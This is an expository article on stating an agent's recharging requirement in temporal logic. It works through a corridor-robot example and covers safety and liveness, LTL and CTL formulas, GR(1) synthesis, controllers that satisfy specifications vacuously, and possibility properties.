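# Requiring an agent always to be able to recharge: liveness constraints and their temporal-logic forms

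## The recharging requirement and the logic used to state it

An agent that runs on a limited store of energy, air or fuel has to keep restoring it. A warehouse robot has to return to its charging dock, and a submarine has to renew its oxygen. Anyone designing or checking such an agent must state this requirement precisely enough for a proof or a computer program to determine whether the agent meets it. They usually use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how a system changes over time. Computer scientists adopted it in the 1970s for programs that are meant to run indefinitely, such as operating systems.

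People have formalised this one English requirement as three different conditions: the agent recharges infinitely often, it can always still reach a charger, or it never holds less energy than it needs to get back to one.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a charger at cell 0. Its battery holds 10 units. In each step the robot moves one cell or waits, and either action uses 1 unit. The battery refills when the robot arrives at cell 0 and stays full while it waits there. If the battery reaches 0 units in any other cell, the robot stops permanently, because nobody retrieves it.

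A state of this system is a pair of numbers, the cell and the charge, and the robot starts at (0, 10). A trip to cell 5 takes five steps out, which brings the robot to (5, 5), and five steps back through (4, 4), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 1). The tenth step uses the last unit of charge and ends at the charger, which returns the robot to (0, 10). The trip is safe but leaves no spare charge. If the robot waits one step in cell 5, it has only 4 units left for the five steps home.

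A trip to cell 6 takes six steps and ends at (6, 4), with 4 units of energy left. The return takes 6. If the robot walks straight back, it passes (5, 3), (4, 2) and (3, 1) and runs out of energy at (2, 0), two cells short of the charger. The mistake was made four steps earlier, when the robot reached (6, 4), because no sequence of moves from there leads to the charger before the energy runs out. Such a state is called a stranded state, and a robot in one can still be moving normally.

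The margin is the charge minus the cell number. At the charger, it is 10. A step away from the charger lowers it by 2, because the robot uses one unit of charge and is one cell further away. Waiting away from the charger lowers it by 1, and a step towards the charger leaves it unchanged. The robot is stranded exactly when the margin is negative. Five steps away from the charger lower the margin from 10 to 0, and a sixth lowers it to −2.

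### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one may have to prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. He started from two older notions for ordinary programs, partial correctness (a program given correct input never stops with a wrong answer) and termination (the program does stop). For the robot, "it never enters cell 6" is a safety property and "it gets to the charger at some point" is a liveness property.

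"Liveness" is a technical word here and has nothing to do with being alive. In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport recalled that he stole both terms from Petri nets, an older formalism for concurrent systems, where they have similar but formally very different meanings. The liveness of a Petri net, he pointed out, is not even a liveness property. (A Petri net is live if, whatever has happened so far, each of its transitions can still fire at some later time. That is a statement about what remains possible, and it will look familiar further down.)

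"Safety" is also a technical term. In ordinary speech, "the submarine must keep renewing its oxygen" is a safety requirement, because people die when it fails. In the technical sense it is a liveness property, because it requires something to keep happening without setting a deadline. Conversely, "the robot never plays music in cell 3" is technically a safety property even though nobody's safety depends on it.

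Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned Lamport's informal descriptions into exact ones. They model one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, or trace. For a run that stops they repeat the last state for ever, so the trip to cell 6 becomes a trace that ends (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) and so on. A property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. The two definitions are then:

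- A property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- A property P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable point and is permanent. Once the robot has entered cell 6, for example, "it never enters cell 6" is false of that trace. A liveness property, by contrast, can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of steps. In a footnote, Alpern and Schneider linked this idea to Cicero's "While there's life there's hope", which fits but does not clear up the confusion about the word "liveness".

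One of their examples is starvation freedom, the property that a process makes progress infinitely often. The "good thing" here is an infinite collection of events, not a single event that one could wait for. "The robot is at the charger infinitely often" has the same form, and one would need the whole infinite trace to show that it fails.

Alpern and Schneider did not claim to have proved their definition correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined. They also considered two narrower definitions. Uniform liveness requires a single continuation that works for every finite beginning. Absolute liveness, which Sistla had proposed, requires the property to be nonempty and every trace in it to work as a continuation of every finite beginning. They thought both too narrow, since the absolute version excludes even "every request eventually gets an answer". Endless recharging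 counts as liveness under all three definitions, including absolute liveness, the narrowest, because a trace that visits the charger infinitely often still does so when any finite beginning is added to it.

"The robot is at the charger infinitely often" is a liveness property by itself, because every finite sequence of states has a continuation that satisfies it. This holds even for a sequence that ends with the robot dead at (2, 0). The definition ranges over all sequences of states, including those that no robot could follow, so (0, 10) can come directly after (2, 0). Combined with the rules of the corridor, the property is no longer a liveness property, because once a finite sequence reaches (6, 4), no continuation that obeys those rules returns the robot to the charger. Lamport (2025) makes a related point in a footnote in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, noting that someone who knows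 which program produced a behaviour can often tell from the program alone that the awaited event will never come.

### Splitting a requirement in two

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, including this combination, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, treating safety properties as the closed sets of traces and liveness properties as the dense ones. The explainer *Defining Safety and Liveness* (2020) shows that the construction also works without topology.

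For any property P, a finite beginning is safe if at least one trace in P starts with it. Let P̄ be the set of all traces whose every finite beginning is safe. P̄ is a safety property that contains P, but it may also contain traces that violate P. For example, if P is "x is 0 at first and 1 eventually", the trace on which x stays 0 forever violates P, but it is in P̄ because all its finite beginnings are safe. Let L be the set of all traces except those in P̄ but outside P. Then P is the intersection of P̄ and L.

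To show that L is a liveness property, we must show that every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning is safe, it has a continuation in P, which is contained in L. If it is not safe, no trace that starts with it is in P̄, so none of those traces is surplus and all of them are in L.

For the robot, let P be the set of traces that start at (0, 10), obey the rules of the corridor and visit the charger infinitely often. A beginning is safe if it obeys the rules and contains no stranded state, so P̄ consists of the rule-abiding traces on which the robot never gets stranded. In this corridor, a robot that never gets stranded also never stops recharging, because every step away from the charger uses a unit, and after ten such steps the robot has either returned to the charger or run out of charge. The safety half is therefore enough by itself. If waiting used no charge, the liveness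 half would be needed to exclude traces such as one where the robot parks in cell 3 with 7 units and stays there for ever, always able to return to the charger but never doing so.

Splitting a property into safety and liveness parts is useful because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every step. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever. The existence of such a split is not remarkable in itself. Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has at least two states, but that decomposition has no obvious use.

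The corridor shows both. Suppose the robot's program lets it step outwards only with a margin of at least 2, and wait away from the charger only with a margin of at least 1. The margin starts at 10 and no permitted step takes it below 0. This invariant ensures that the robot never gets stranded. Away from cell 0, the charge is a whole number that drops with every step. It cannot keep dropping forever without falling below the charge needed to get home, so the robot must eventually return after each departure.

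Adding a deadline turns the recharging requirement from a liveness property into a safety property. The requirement "the robot is at the charger at least once in every k steps", for some fixed k, is called bounded recurrence here. It is a safety property because k consecutive steps without a visit violate it, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), a Computer Things newsletter piece on software modelling, gives the everyday example of a batch job that must start at least once per hour.

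Requiring an agent to recharge "infinitely often" sets no deadline. Lamport asks what such a requirement is worth, since no one lives forever, and answers that liveness is useless in theory but useful in practice. It is usually easier to prove that a program finishes eventually than to prove when, and a program that never finishes cannot meet any deadline. Working out why it finishes also shows the prover what has to happen first. In the corridor, the battery imposes a deadline, since a robot that keeps recharging forever under these rules must do so at least every ten steps.

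### Operators for one trace

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed a compact notation for such requirements. Pnueli described a system by its set of states, a relation that fixes which states can follow each state, and an initial state. He thought this description covered programs that drive robots, although all his worked examples are ordinary software. The corridor also fits it. He borrowed two operators, F and G, from tense logic, the philosophers' logic of past and future, to express facts about a run. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the version now in general use, also has the operators X and U.

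An LTL formula is true or false at a given moment on a single trace. Let c stand for "the robot is at the charger".

- **X** ("next"): X c is true if the robot is at the charger one step from now, as it is when a robot at (1, 1) steps home.
- **F** ("finally"): F c is true if the robot is at the charger now or at some later moment.
- **G** ("globally"): G ¬(cell = 6) is true if the robot is not in cell 6 now and never enters it later. The sign ¬ means "not".
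- **U** ("until"): (charge > 0) U c is true if the robot is at the charger now or gets there later, and has charge left at every moment before that.

In Pnueli's logic, unlike the one he borrowed from, the future includes the present, so F c is already true of a robot standing at the charger.

F and G can be combined, and their order matters. FG c means that from some moment on, the robot is always at the charger. GF c means that at every moment, the robot is at the charger or will be there later; that is, for every time t there is a time t′ ≥ t at which c holds. This is equivalent to visiting the charger infinitely often. If there were only finitely many visits, one would be the last, and F c would be false at the next moment.

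### Quantifiers for a branching future

A trace records only what happens. At (5, 5) the robot can turn back or step into cell 6, but a trace in which it turns back does not show that it could have gone on to cell 6. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed in 1981, represents the future as a tree with a branch for every possible step. A CTL formula is true or false at a state, and every temporal operator in it directly follows a path quantifier.

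- **A** ("all paths"): AF c is true at a state if the robot gets to the charger on every path from there. At (5, 5) it is false, because one path leads into cell 6.
- **E** ("there exists a path"): EF c is true at a state if the robot gets to the charger on at least one path from there. At (5, 5) it is true, because the robot can turn round. At (6, 4) it is false.

Combining the two gives AG EF c, which means that at every state on every path, at least one path leads to the charger, though the robot need not take it. Computer Things illustrates the same pattern with a phone that its owner should always be able to turn off, even if the owner never does.

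Lamport calls this kind of condition "always eventually possible" and does not call it a property. A property is something that a single behaviour either has or lacks, and one behaviour does not show what else might have happened. AG EF c is therefore neither a safety property nor a liveness property as defined above, and no LTL formula is equivalent to it. The decomposition theorem does not apply to it either; Manolios and Trefler, who later extended Alpern and Schneider's characterisation, describe the original as linear-time.

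Whether AG EF c is true also depends on which moves the model includes, even when the corridor and battery stay the same. If the tree contains every move that the corridor physically allows, the formula is false at (0, 10), because one path leads to (6, 4). If the tree contains only the moves of a robot whose program keeps the margin at 0 or above, the formula is true.

### The three requirements

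The robot's charge is e, and the number of steps back to cell 0 is d, which in this corridor equals the robot's cell number.

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | GF c | It is at the charger infinitely often. |
| Retained ability | AG EF c | From every state it can get into, some path leads to the charger. |
| Energy budget | G (e ≥ d) | Its charge never falls below the cost of the way back. |

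A robot that never leaves cell 0 meets all of them. Computer Things notes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, and the usual remedy is to add a liveness property that forces it to act. That does not work here, because a robot that sits on its charger forever also satisfies GF c. A specification for a useful robot must therefore state its task as well as the recharging requirement. For GF c, there are algorithms that try to derive a controller from the two together.

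## First view: the agent must recharge infinitely often

People who plan robot missions in temporal logic usually write a task that must be repeated forever as a GF formula. *Optimal Path Planning for Surveillance with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Smith, Tůmová and colleagues, 2011) gives "the robot is recharging" as an example of a proposition that a mission formula can use. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) uses one GF goal per region to make a robot search four regions again and again, and visiting a charger would be a fifth goal.

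Unlike AG EF c, GF c requires the robot to go to the charger, but it leaves the timing to the planner. Adding "at least every eight steps" would rule out the trip to cell 5 of the corridor, which takes ten steps. GF c can also be combined with other goals using "and". For example, GF c ∧ GF (cell = 5) describes a robot that keeps working in cell 5 and keeps recharging, in any order and as often as suits the rest of its mission.

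However, the formula places no condition on energy, so a robot that visits its charger once every million steps satisfies it. In the corridor, the battery rules out such a plan, but Smith and colleagues' model includes travel times and no battery. Adding GF c to that model would produce a route that keeps returning to the charger, but it would not ensure that the robot survives from one visit to the next.

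### A route that ends in a loop

If only the robot's own moves change anything, a planner can fix the whole route in advance. The route is infinite, but the planner can describe it as a finite path to a loop that the robot repeats forever. In the corridor, a robot that starts at the charger is already on its loop, which is the ten-step trip to cell 5 and back.

Smith and colleagues compute such routes for any mission of the form φ ∧ GF π, where π is a proposition that must keep recurring and φ is the rest of the mission, written in LTL:

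1. They draw the map as a graph, with places as nodes and travel times on the edges.
2. They translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace state by state and accepts it if some run of the machine passes through a marked state infinitely often. For "gather data infinitely often and upload data infinitely often" the machine has three states, which record how far the robot has got with the current round of gathering and uploading.
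3. They combine the map and the machine into one graph, whose nodes are pairs of a place and a machine state. A map with four places gives 12 nodes.
4. They search this graph for a loop that passes through a marked node and that the robot can reach from its start. Deleting the machine's half of each pair leaves the route.

Usually many loops qualify, and Smith and colleagues choose one that minimises the longest time between consecutive visits to π. If π is c, the robot's longest absence from the charger is as short as the mission allows. For GF c ∧ GF (cell = 5) in the corridor, this absence is ten steps.

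Smith and colleagues prove that an irregular route never achieves shorter gaps than the best loop. They start with a best route. The graph is finite, so some marked node recurs infinitely often, and they cut the route into pieces at that node. For each piece, they record the time from the cut to the first visit to π, the longest gap between visits inside the piece, and the time from the last visit to the next cut. Only finitely many combinations of these three times occur. Among the combinations that keep recurring, they pick a piece whose first visit comes soonest and repeat it forever. The end of the piece now joins its own beginning, which is no longer than the beginnings that used to follow it, so the loop has no gap longer than those that kept recurring on the original route.

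This measure ignores any gap that does not keep recurring, so a single very long gap near the start does not affect it. That suits long-term data gathering, the application Smith and colleagues had in mind, but a battery runs out during the first gap that is too long. Smith and colleagues also describe a variant that counts every gap from the start, which a planner would need if its model leaves out the battery.

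They tried the method on a miniature car in a taped-out road network with three bays for gathering data and two for uploading it. The recurring proposition was uploading, not recharging. The simplest mission was to keep gathering and uploading data, using any of the bays. Its best route had at most 6.23 metres between uploads, which the car took up to 2.5 minutes to drive. The route also included two upload bays in a row, with nothing new to upload at the second, because the formula allowed it. A longer formula removed the pointless visit without increasing the longest gap. Requiring visits to all three gathering bays raised that gap to 9.13 metres, and also closing one road raised it to 10.48 metres. The slowest of the seven missions took about 8 seconds to plan, although in the worst case planning time grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

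The car did not always follow its route. In 50 trials of each manoeuvre, it failed at three left turns, one right turn, three entries into a bay and one exit. Each failure put the car somewhere the plan did not cover, and the method could not recover.

### A strategy against the environment

Reactive synthesis replaces the fixed route with a strategy, a rule that picks the next move based on what has happened so far. Everything the agent does not control, such as doors, people and slipping wheels, is treated as a second player called the environment, which is assumed to make the moves that are worst for the agent. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' version, the environment moves first in each step and the robot responds. A specification is realizable if some controller meets it against every allowed environment. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win.

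For GF c the winning region is the set

νX μY ((c ∧ Cpre(X)) ∨ Cpre(Y)).

X and Y are sets of states. Cpre(X), the controllable predecessor of X, contains every state from which the agent can answer any move by the environment with one that leads into X. To evaluate μ, one starts with Y empty and applies the formula repeatedly until Y stops growing. To evaluate ν, one starts with X as the set of all states and repeats the whole calculation until X stops shrinking.

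The inner calculation finds the states from which the agent can force a visit to the charger and be in X one step later. The outer calculation then replaces X with this set. After the first round, X contains the states from which the agent can force one visit, and after the second round, two visits. Once X stops shrinking, the agent can force infinitely many visits from any state left in X.

The corridor has no environment yet, so a state belongs to Cpre(X) if one of the robot's moves leads into X. The 61 states are (0, 10) and, for each of cells 1 to 6, every charge from 0 to 9.

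The first inner pass puts (0, 10), the only state at the charger, into Y. The second adds the states in cell 1 with at least 1 unit of charge, because the robot can move from there to the charger. The third adds those in cell 2 with at least 2 units; from (2, 2), for example, the robot can move to (1, 1). The passes continue one cell at a time until the seventh adds the states in cell 6 with at least 6 units, and the eighth adds nothing. Y now holds the 40 states in which the charge is at least the distance to the charger. The outer calculation makes this set the new X and repeats the inner passes. From (0, 10) the robot can wait or move to (1, 9), and both resulting states are in X, so the second round gives the same 40 states and the calculation ends.

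The other 21 states are those with a negative margin, including six in which the battery is already empty. The requirement doesn't mention energy, but it leads to the condition e ≥ d because the model includes the battery. The passes also provide a strategy, since the robot gets home if it always moves to a state that joined Y in an earlier pass than its current state did.

The outer calculation changed nothing here, but it matters when a robot can reach a charger and then never recharge again. Suppose a second charger stands at the bottom of a one-way ramp, and a robot that has charged there must move on into a room with no charger. In the first round, every state from which the robot can reach this charger counts as winning. The second round removes the charger itself, because none of its successors is in X, along with the states from which the robot can reach no other charger.

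Suppose we add a door between cells 2 and 3 that someone else can keep shut for as long as they like. From cells 3 to 6, the robot can no longer guarantee that it will get back to the charger, however much charge it has. The winning region shrinks to 18 states, all in cells 0 to 2, so the robot leaves the region as soon as it goes through the door into cell 3.

With several goals, the algorithm computes a set for each goal, and the strategy pursues the goals in a fixed cycle. Without the door, all 40 states are still winning for GF c ∧ GF (cell = 5). For GF c ∧ GF (cell = 6), the computation ends with the empty set because the battery cannot hold enough charge for the round trip.

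### Assumptions that imply guarantees

A designer who wants the robot to work beyond the door has to assume something about the door. The usual format for this is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write such a specification as an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees by the robot, with the same three parts on each side. For the corridor it could look like this:

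| | Assumption about the door | Guarantee by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | It is open. | It is at (0, 10). |
| At every step | It does not shut on a robot in the doorway. | It obeys the rules of the corridor and does not pass a shut door. |
| Infinitely often | It is open. | It is at the charger; it is in cell 5. |

The last row is the formula GF open → (GF c ∧ GF (cell = 5)). GF open is a fairness assumption, which means it assumes that the environment does something helpful infinitely often. It sets no deadline, so the robot's battery can still run out before the door opens, a weakness covered under the third view. If the environment breaks an assumption, the implication is true whatever the robot does, so the robot no longer has to meet its guarantees. The discussion of run-time enforcement covers how to repair a wrong assumption during a run.

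Designers accept the fixed format because synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take so long. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a case study with a small robot, explains that the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A quantity that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ passes four billion at n = 5. For GR(1), Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a bound proportional to n³, where n is the number of states. This comparison makes GR(1) look slightly better than it is, because the second bound counts states rather than symbols in the formula, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. Ten yes-or-no propositions can produce 1,024 states.

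The GR(1) format excludes some requirements, such as the FG formulas that Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention, so one could not require the robot to dock permanently from some unspecified time on. It can still express the recharging requirement, since GF c is one of its building blocks. According to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a GR(1) specification language, the format also covers most of the well-known patterns that practitioners write in LTL.

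### Missions that no controller can meet

A GF goal is easy to add to a mission, but the result may be unrealizable. In an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot searches four regions for Nemo and must stay where it is, with its camera on, for as long as it sees him. If a designer puts a charger in one of the other regions and adds GF c, no controller can meet the new specification, because Nemo may appear and never leave, and the robot would then have to stay where it is forever. The designer could assume that Nemo disappears infinitely often. Changing the goal to GF (c ∨ Nemo is in view) would also work formally, but then the robot would not have to recharge during the one activity that keeps it away from the charger.

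*Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (Abd Alrahman, Braberman and colleagues, 2020) describes a drone that photographs two locations. Its controller decides when to take off, fly to a location, take a picture, switch to economy mode and land. The environment decides when the drone arrives and when it gets a low-battery or critical-battery alert. The drone may land only after photographing both locations or after a critical alert. After a low-battery alert, it must switch to economy mode before continuing its survey, and after a critical alert, it must land before doing anything else. The recurring goal is GF land, which corresponds to GF c.

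No controller exists for this drone. In the standard form of the problem, the environment picks the next event from all possible events, including the actions the controller has offered. It can therefore send battery alerts forever, so that the drone never lands. Abd Alrahman and colleagues rightly call this unrealistic, because the warnings that the battery is flat are stopping the drone from landing.

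One can reply that it is useful to learn that a specification is unrealizable before anyone has built the robot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues trace unrealizability to contradictory instructions, tasks that the map makes impossible, or an environment that can block the robot. In their own mission to herd dogs, cats and mice, an early rule about cats contradicted two rules about dogs, and they noticed because the algorithm produced no controller.

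The robot's physics can also make a task impossible. In *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) consider a robot that must visit two rooms and avoid the door between them whenever it is closed. A heavy robot may be unable to stop in time when the door starts to close. Their software proposes extra conditions that would make the task possible, such as the door not closing while the robot is within a metre of it, and explains them to the user in simple terms. I find no fault with this approach, but somebody still has to judge whether the door will behave that way.

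### Meeting the specification the wrong way

For the drone, the obvious extra assumption is that at most one alert of each kind occurs between two flight commands. A controller now exists, but it is useless. It makes the drone take off and hover without ever commanding a flight, so no arrival can occur and the only possible environment events are the two alerts. The critical alert must eventually come, and then the drone lands. This satisfies GF land and all the other rules, but the drone never photographs anything. Abd Alrahman and colleagues call this cornering the environment. They did find an assumption that works, which allows each alert only once and only after a flight command, but they present it as evidence of how hard such assumptions are to get right.

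The goal is partly at fault, since GF land does not require photographs. But adding "photograph both locations infinitely often" would not have helped, because the environment could send a critical alert during every survey, making the mission unrealizable again.

Their remedy, run-to-completion control, changes the rules of the game between controller and environment. The controller may delay the environment for a finite time while it carries out a sequence of actions. When it gives way, it must allow every event the environment could produce, and it may not interrupt the environment's turn. Neither side may keep the other waiting for ever. The controller must meet this requirement unconditionally. If it had to give way only when the environment behaved fairly, it could win by blocking the environment for ever, because the blocked environment would then violate its own side of the requirement.

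Under these rules, the number of alerts needs no cap, because the controller eventually gets its turn and can land the drone however many arrive. Hovering also stops working, because the environment can now send low-battery alerts forever without sending a critical one, and the drone must then finish its survey before it may land.

Abd Alrahman and colleagues support the method with this reworked example and with proofs, but they report no drone trials or running times. They show how to translate the new problem into a standard one by adding explicit events with which each side hands over its turn. The method takes time at most proportional to n·m·|S|³, where n is the number of fairness assumptions, m is the number of recurring goals and |S| is the number of states in the environment model.

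A controller can also succeed by making an assumption false. Suppose robots A and B share one dock, and A's specification is GF (dock free) → GF c. While B is charging, A parks across the exit. B can never leave, so the dock is never free again and the implication is true even though A never recharges. Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their framework also wins if it prevents the environment from reaching its goals.

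Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show that existing software produces such strategies. In their example, two robots move in a six-cell maze, and each must keep visiting two corners. The first robot's specification assumes that the second keeps reaching its own corners. The synthesis tool slugs returned a strategy in which the first robot parks forever, either in one of the second robot's corners or in the middle passage.

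The cause is visible in the formula for the winning region. With one fairness assumption GF a, it becomes

νX μY νW ((c ∧ Cpre(X)) ∨ Cpre(Y) ∨ (¬a ∧ Cpre(W))).

The last part, which is new, adds states in which a is false and from which the agent can keep it false or make progress towards the charger. The agent needs this part for legitimate waiting, as when A stands aside until B leaves the dock. But the same part also admits states from which A can only keep B in the dock. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022) describes the standard calculation as finding the states from which the robot can either move on to its next goal or falsify the assumptions. If there is no assumption, a is true everywhere, so the last part is empty and the formula is again the one for the corridor.

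DeCastro and colleagues deal with the problem by requiring at the outset that a robot that meets its guarantees cannot falsify the assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues build a similar condition into the synthesis, requiring that at every point of a run the environment still has some way to fulfil its assumptions. Their algorithm nests four calculations instead of the standard three, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of states. In the maze, it finds the desired strategy, in which the first robot waits for the second to pass and both keep reaching their corners.

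They point out that no rewriting of the GR(1) formula could have achieved this, because the new condition, like AG EF c, is not a property of single traces. In the dock example, the new condition is AG EF (dock free).

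## Second view: the agent must always be able to get back to a charger

AG EF (dock free) requires that robot B always be able to leave the dock, but not that it actually leave. For the robot's own recharging, the same form is AG EF c, which requires the robot always to have a way back to a charger but not to use it.

This view requires only that the agent be able to return, because an agent often has a good reason not to return now but hardly ever has a good reason to enter a place it cannot leave. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares avoiding such places to the way skiers avoid a slope into a valley with no lift back up. *Hierarchical Motion Planning under Probabilistic Temporal Tasks and Safe-Return Constraints* (Guo, Liao and colleagues, 2023) gives similar examples of a rescue robot that should avoid rooms with one-way doors and a planetary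 rover that should avoid valleys it can descend into but not climb out of.

Adding GF c made the search for Nemo unrealizable, because the robot had to stay with Nemo and he might never leave. The weaker requirement AG EF c avoids this conflict in a model without a battery, because Nemo might also leave, so a path to the charger always exists. If the model includes a battery, the conflict returns, because the robot eventually has just enough charge to get home and must go even if Nemo is still there.

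### Why no LTL formula expresses it

Two small systems are enough to prove that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF c. In both, the robot starts in cell 1 and waiting uses no energy.

- In system 1, the robot can wait in cell 1 for as long as it likes or step to the charger, where it then stays.
- In system 2, the motor is broken and the robot can only wait in cell 1.

System 2 has a single trace, on which the robot waits forever. System 1 has that trace and also every trace on which the robot waits for a while and then goes to the charger. AG EF c is true of system 1 and false of system 2.

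Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF c. A system satisfies an LTL formula exactly when all its traces do. System 1 would satisfy φ, so the trace of endless waiting would satisfy φ. But that is the only trace of system 2, so system 2 would also satisfy φ. This contradicts the assumed equivalence, because system 2 does not satisfy AG EF c.

The proof uses only the fact that LTL formulas are evaluated on one trace at a time, so a richer language for single traces would not help. In *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998), Lamport credits the result to his *"Sometime" is sometimes "not never"* (1980), which examined the logical foundations of temporal logic for concurrent programs. Reward functions have a related limitation, covered in the discussion of small failure probabilities.

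This matters to engineers who work by refinement, replacing a rough design with a more detailed one whose traces all belong to the rough design. Any LTL formula true of the rough design remains true of the detailed one, but AG EF c may not, since system 2 is a refinement of system 1. Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026) mentions this problem and adds that two common modelling tools, Alloy and TLA+, have no built-in operator for possibility. For plain EF c, an engineer can work around this by using the tool to check G ¬c and looking for a counterexample. The workaround does not extend to AG EF c, and even for EF c it only shows that the charger is reachable from at least one starting state, not from all.

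### The link to endless recharging

AG EF c is still closely related to GF c, because it holds exactly when every finite run of the system extends to an infinite run that satisfies GF c.

If a finite run can be extended to visit chargers infinitely often, the robot can reach a charger from the run's last state, so EF c is true there. Conversely, if AG EF c holds, any finite run can be extended to reach a charger. After one more step, the robot is still in a reachable state, so it can reach a charger again. Repeating this forever produces a run with infinitely many visits. The argument assumes that every state has a next step and that the system consists only of starting states and permitted steps, with no fairness conditions.

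Theorists call GF c a relative liveness property of such a system because the continuations that satisfy it also follow the system's rules. GF c is not a relative liveness property of the full corridor, because of the stranded states, but it is one if the robot's program keeps the margin at 0 or above.

Lamport calls a related property machine closure. A specification that combines permitted steps with a liveness condition is machine closed if every finite run of permitted steps can be continued, using permitted steps, so that the liveness condition holds. AG EF c therefore holds exactly when adding GF c to the rules gives a machine-closed specification. In that case, a controller can put off recharging at any point and still be able to satisfy GF c later. Otherwise, it has to look ahead before each step to check that GF c will still be achievable.

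Lamport proves one direction of the link for the more general case of systems that may have their own fairness conditions, and uses it as a proof method. To show that something is always possible, one picks a subset of the system's steps and shows that if the system takes only those steps from some point on, the thing happens again and again. His example has two counters, x and y, which start at 0. Each step changes x by 1 or, if x is 0, changes y by 1. To prove that y = 17 is always possible, he allows only steps that move x towards 0 and then y towards 17. In the corridor, the subset would contain only steps towards the charger, so proving that the robot can always return means giving it a rule for returning.

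### Lamport's objection

Lamport thinks such a proof establishes nothing useful about the system itself. In a later note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he writes: "One never wants to assert possibility properties as correctness properties of a system." People may want it to be possible for a customer to withdraw money from a cash machine, but even someone without an account could do so if a medium-sized meteorite hit the machine. They really want a customer who presses the right buttons to get the money. Lamport accepts possibility proofs only as a check on the model. If nobody in the model can press a button, for example, the model is wrong.

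For the robot, the same rewriting gives the LTL formula G (recall → F c), which means that whenever someone recalls the robot, it gets to the charger. If a recall can come at any moment, the robot has to stay out of places it cannot leave, but it does not have to return to the charger unless someone recalls it. The formula therefore captures most of what people want from AG EF c, if the designer adds a recall signal to the model.

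It also requires more, because the robot has to reach the charger whatever the environment does, whereas EF c is true if even one possible path reaches it. Lamport's objection is a good reason to distrust EF c as a definition of "can", but not to drop the requirement that the robot be able to return, which his own version preserves.

### Three strengths of "can"

Suppose again that someone else may shut the door between cells 2 and 3. The robot is in cell 5, the door is open, and waiting uses no battery power. "The robot can get back to a charger" could then mean at least three things.

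EF c is the weakest condition because it requires only that some combination of moves by the robot and the environment leads to a charger. It can be true even if the robot can't reach a charger without the environment's cooperation.

Strong cyclic planning, a technique from AI planning, has a stronger requirement: the plan must still have a path to the goal from every state it might lead to. Such a plan may repeat steps for a while, as when the robot waits at the door and tries again. It succeeds under fair chance, meaning that if the robot repeats a step often enough, every possible outcome of that step eventually occurs.

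The strongest version is ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F c, a formula of alternating-time temporal logic, which extends CTL to several players. It is true if the agent has a strategy that gets it to the charger whatever the other players do.

| Behaviour of the door | EF c | Strong cyclic plan | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F c |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always stays open. | true | exists | true |
| It can shut, but can always open again. | true | exists | false |
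| It can shut and lock for good. | true | does not exist | false |

If waiting uses charge, fair chance no longer guarantees success. Suppose the robot reaches the door at (3, 7) and the door is open half the time, independently at each step. The robot can try five times, with 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units left, so there is a 1 in 32 chance that the door is closed every time and the robot gets stranded. Because this can happen, no strong cyclic plan exists.

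With a battery and a door that can shut at any time, EF c is true in the 40 states with a non-negative margin, as long as the door can open in time. The other two conditions are true only in the 18 of these states that lie on the charger's side of the door. Requiring EF c lets the robot work in cell 5, while requiring either of the others keeps it from ever going through the door.

### Return without interference

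In *Maintainability*, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) propose a compromise for agents that others keep disturbing. They consider stabilizability, the standard notion in control theory, too strict for many useful systems because it requires the system to reach a set of good states and keep returning to it whatever happens. If someone keeps putting obstacles in front of a robot, no controller can keep the space in front of it clear.

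Their weaker notion, maintainability, only requires the system to get back when left alone for long enough. They distinguish the agent's own actions from exogenous actions, which the agent does not control. A control rule K assigns one of the agent's actions to each state. The closure of K is the set of all states the system can reach through K and any exogenous actions. The system is k-maintainable if some K leads from every state in its closure to a good state in at most k steps, provided no exogenous action intervenes.

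Suppose the corridor robot has unlimited charge and can open the door by pressing a button next to it. From cell 6 with the door shut, it needs six steps to walk home and one to press the button, so the system is 7-maintainable. It is not stabilizable, because someone could shut the door every time the robot opens it. Without the button, the system is not even maintainable, because if someone shut the door once, the robot could not open it, even if nobody interfered again.

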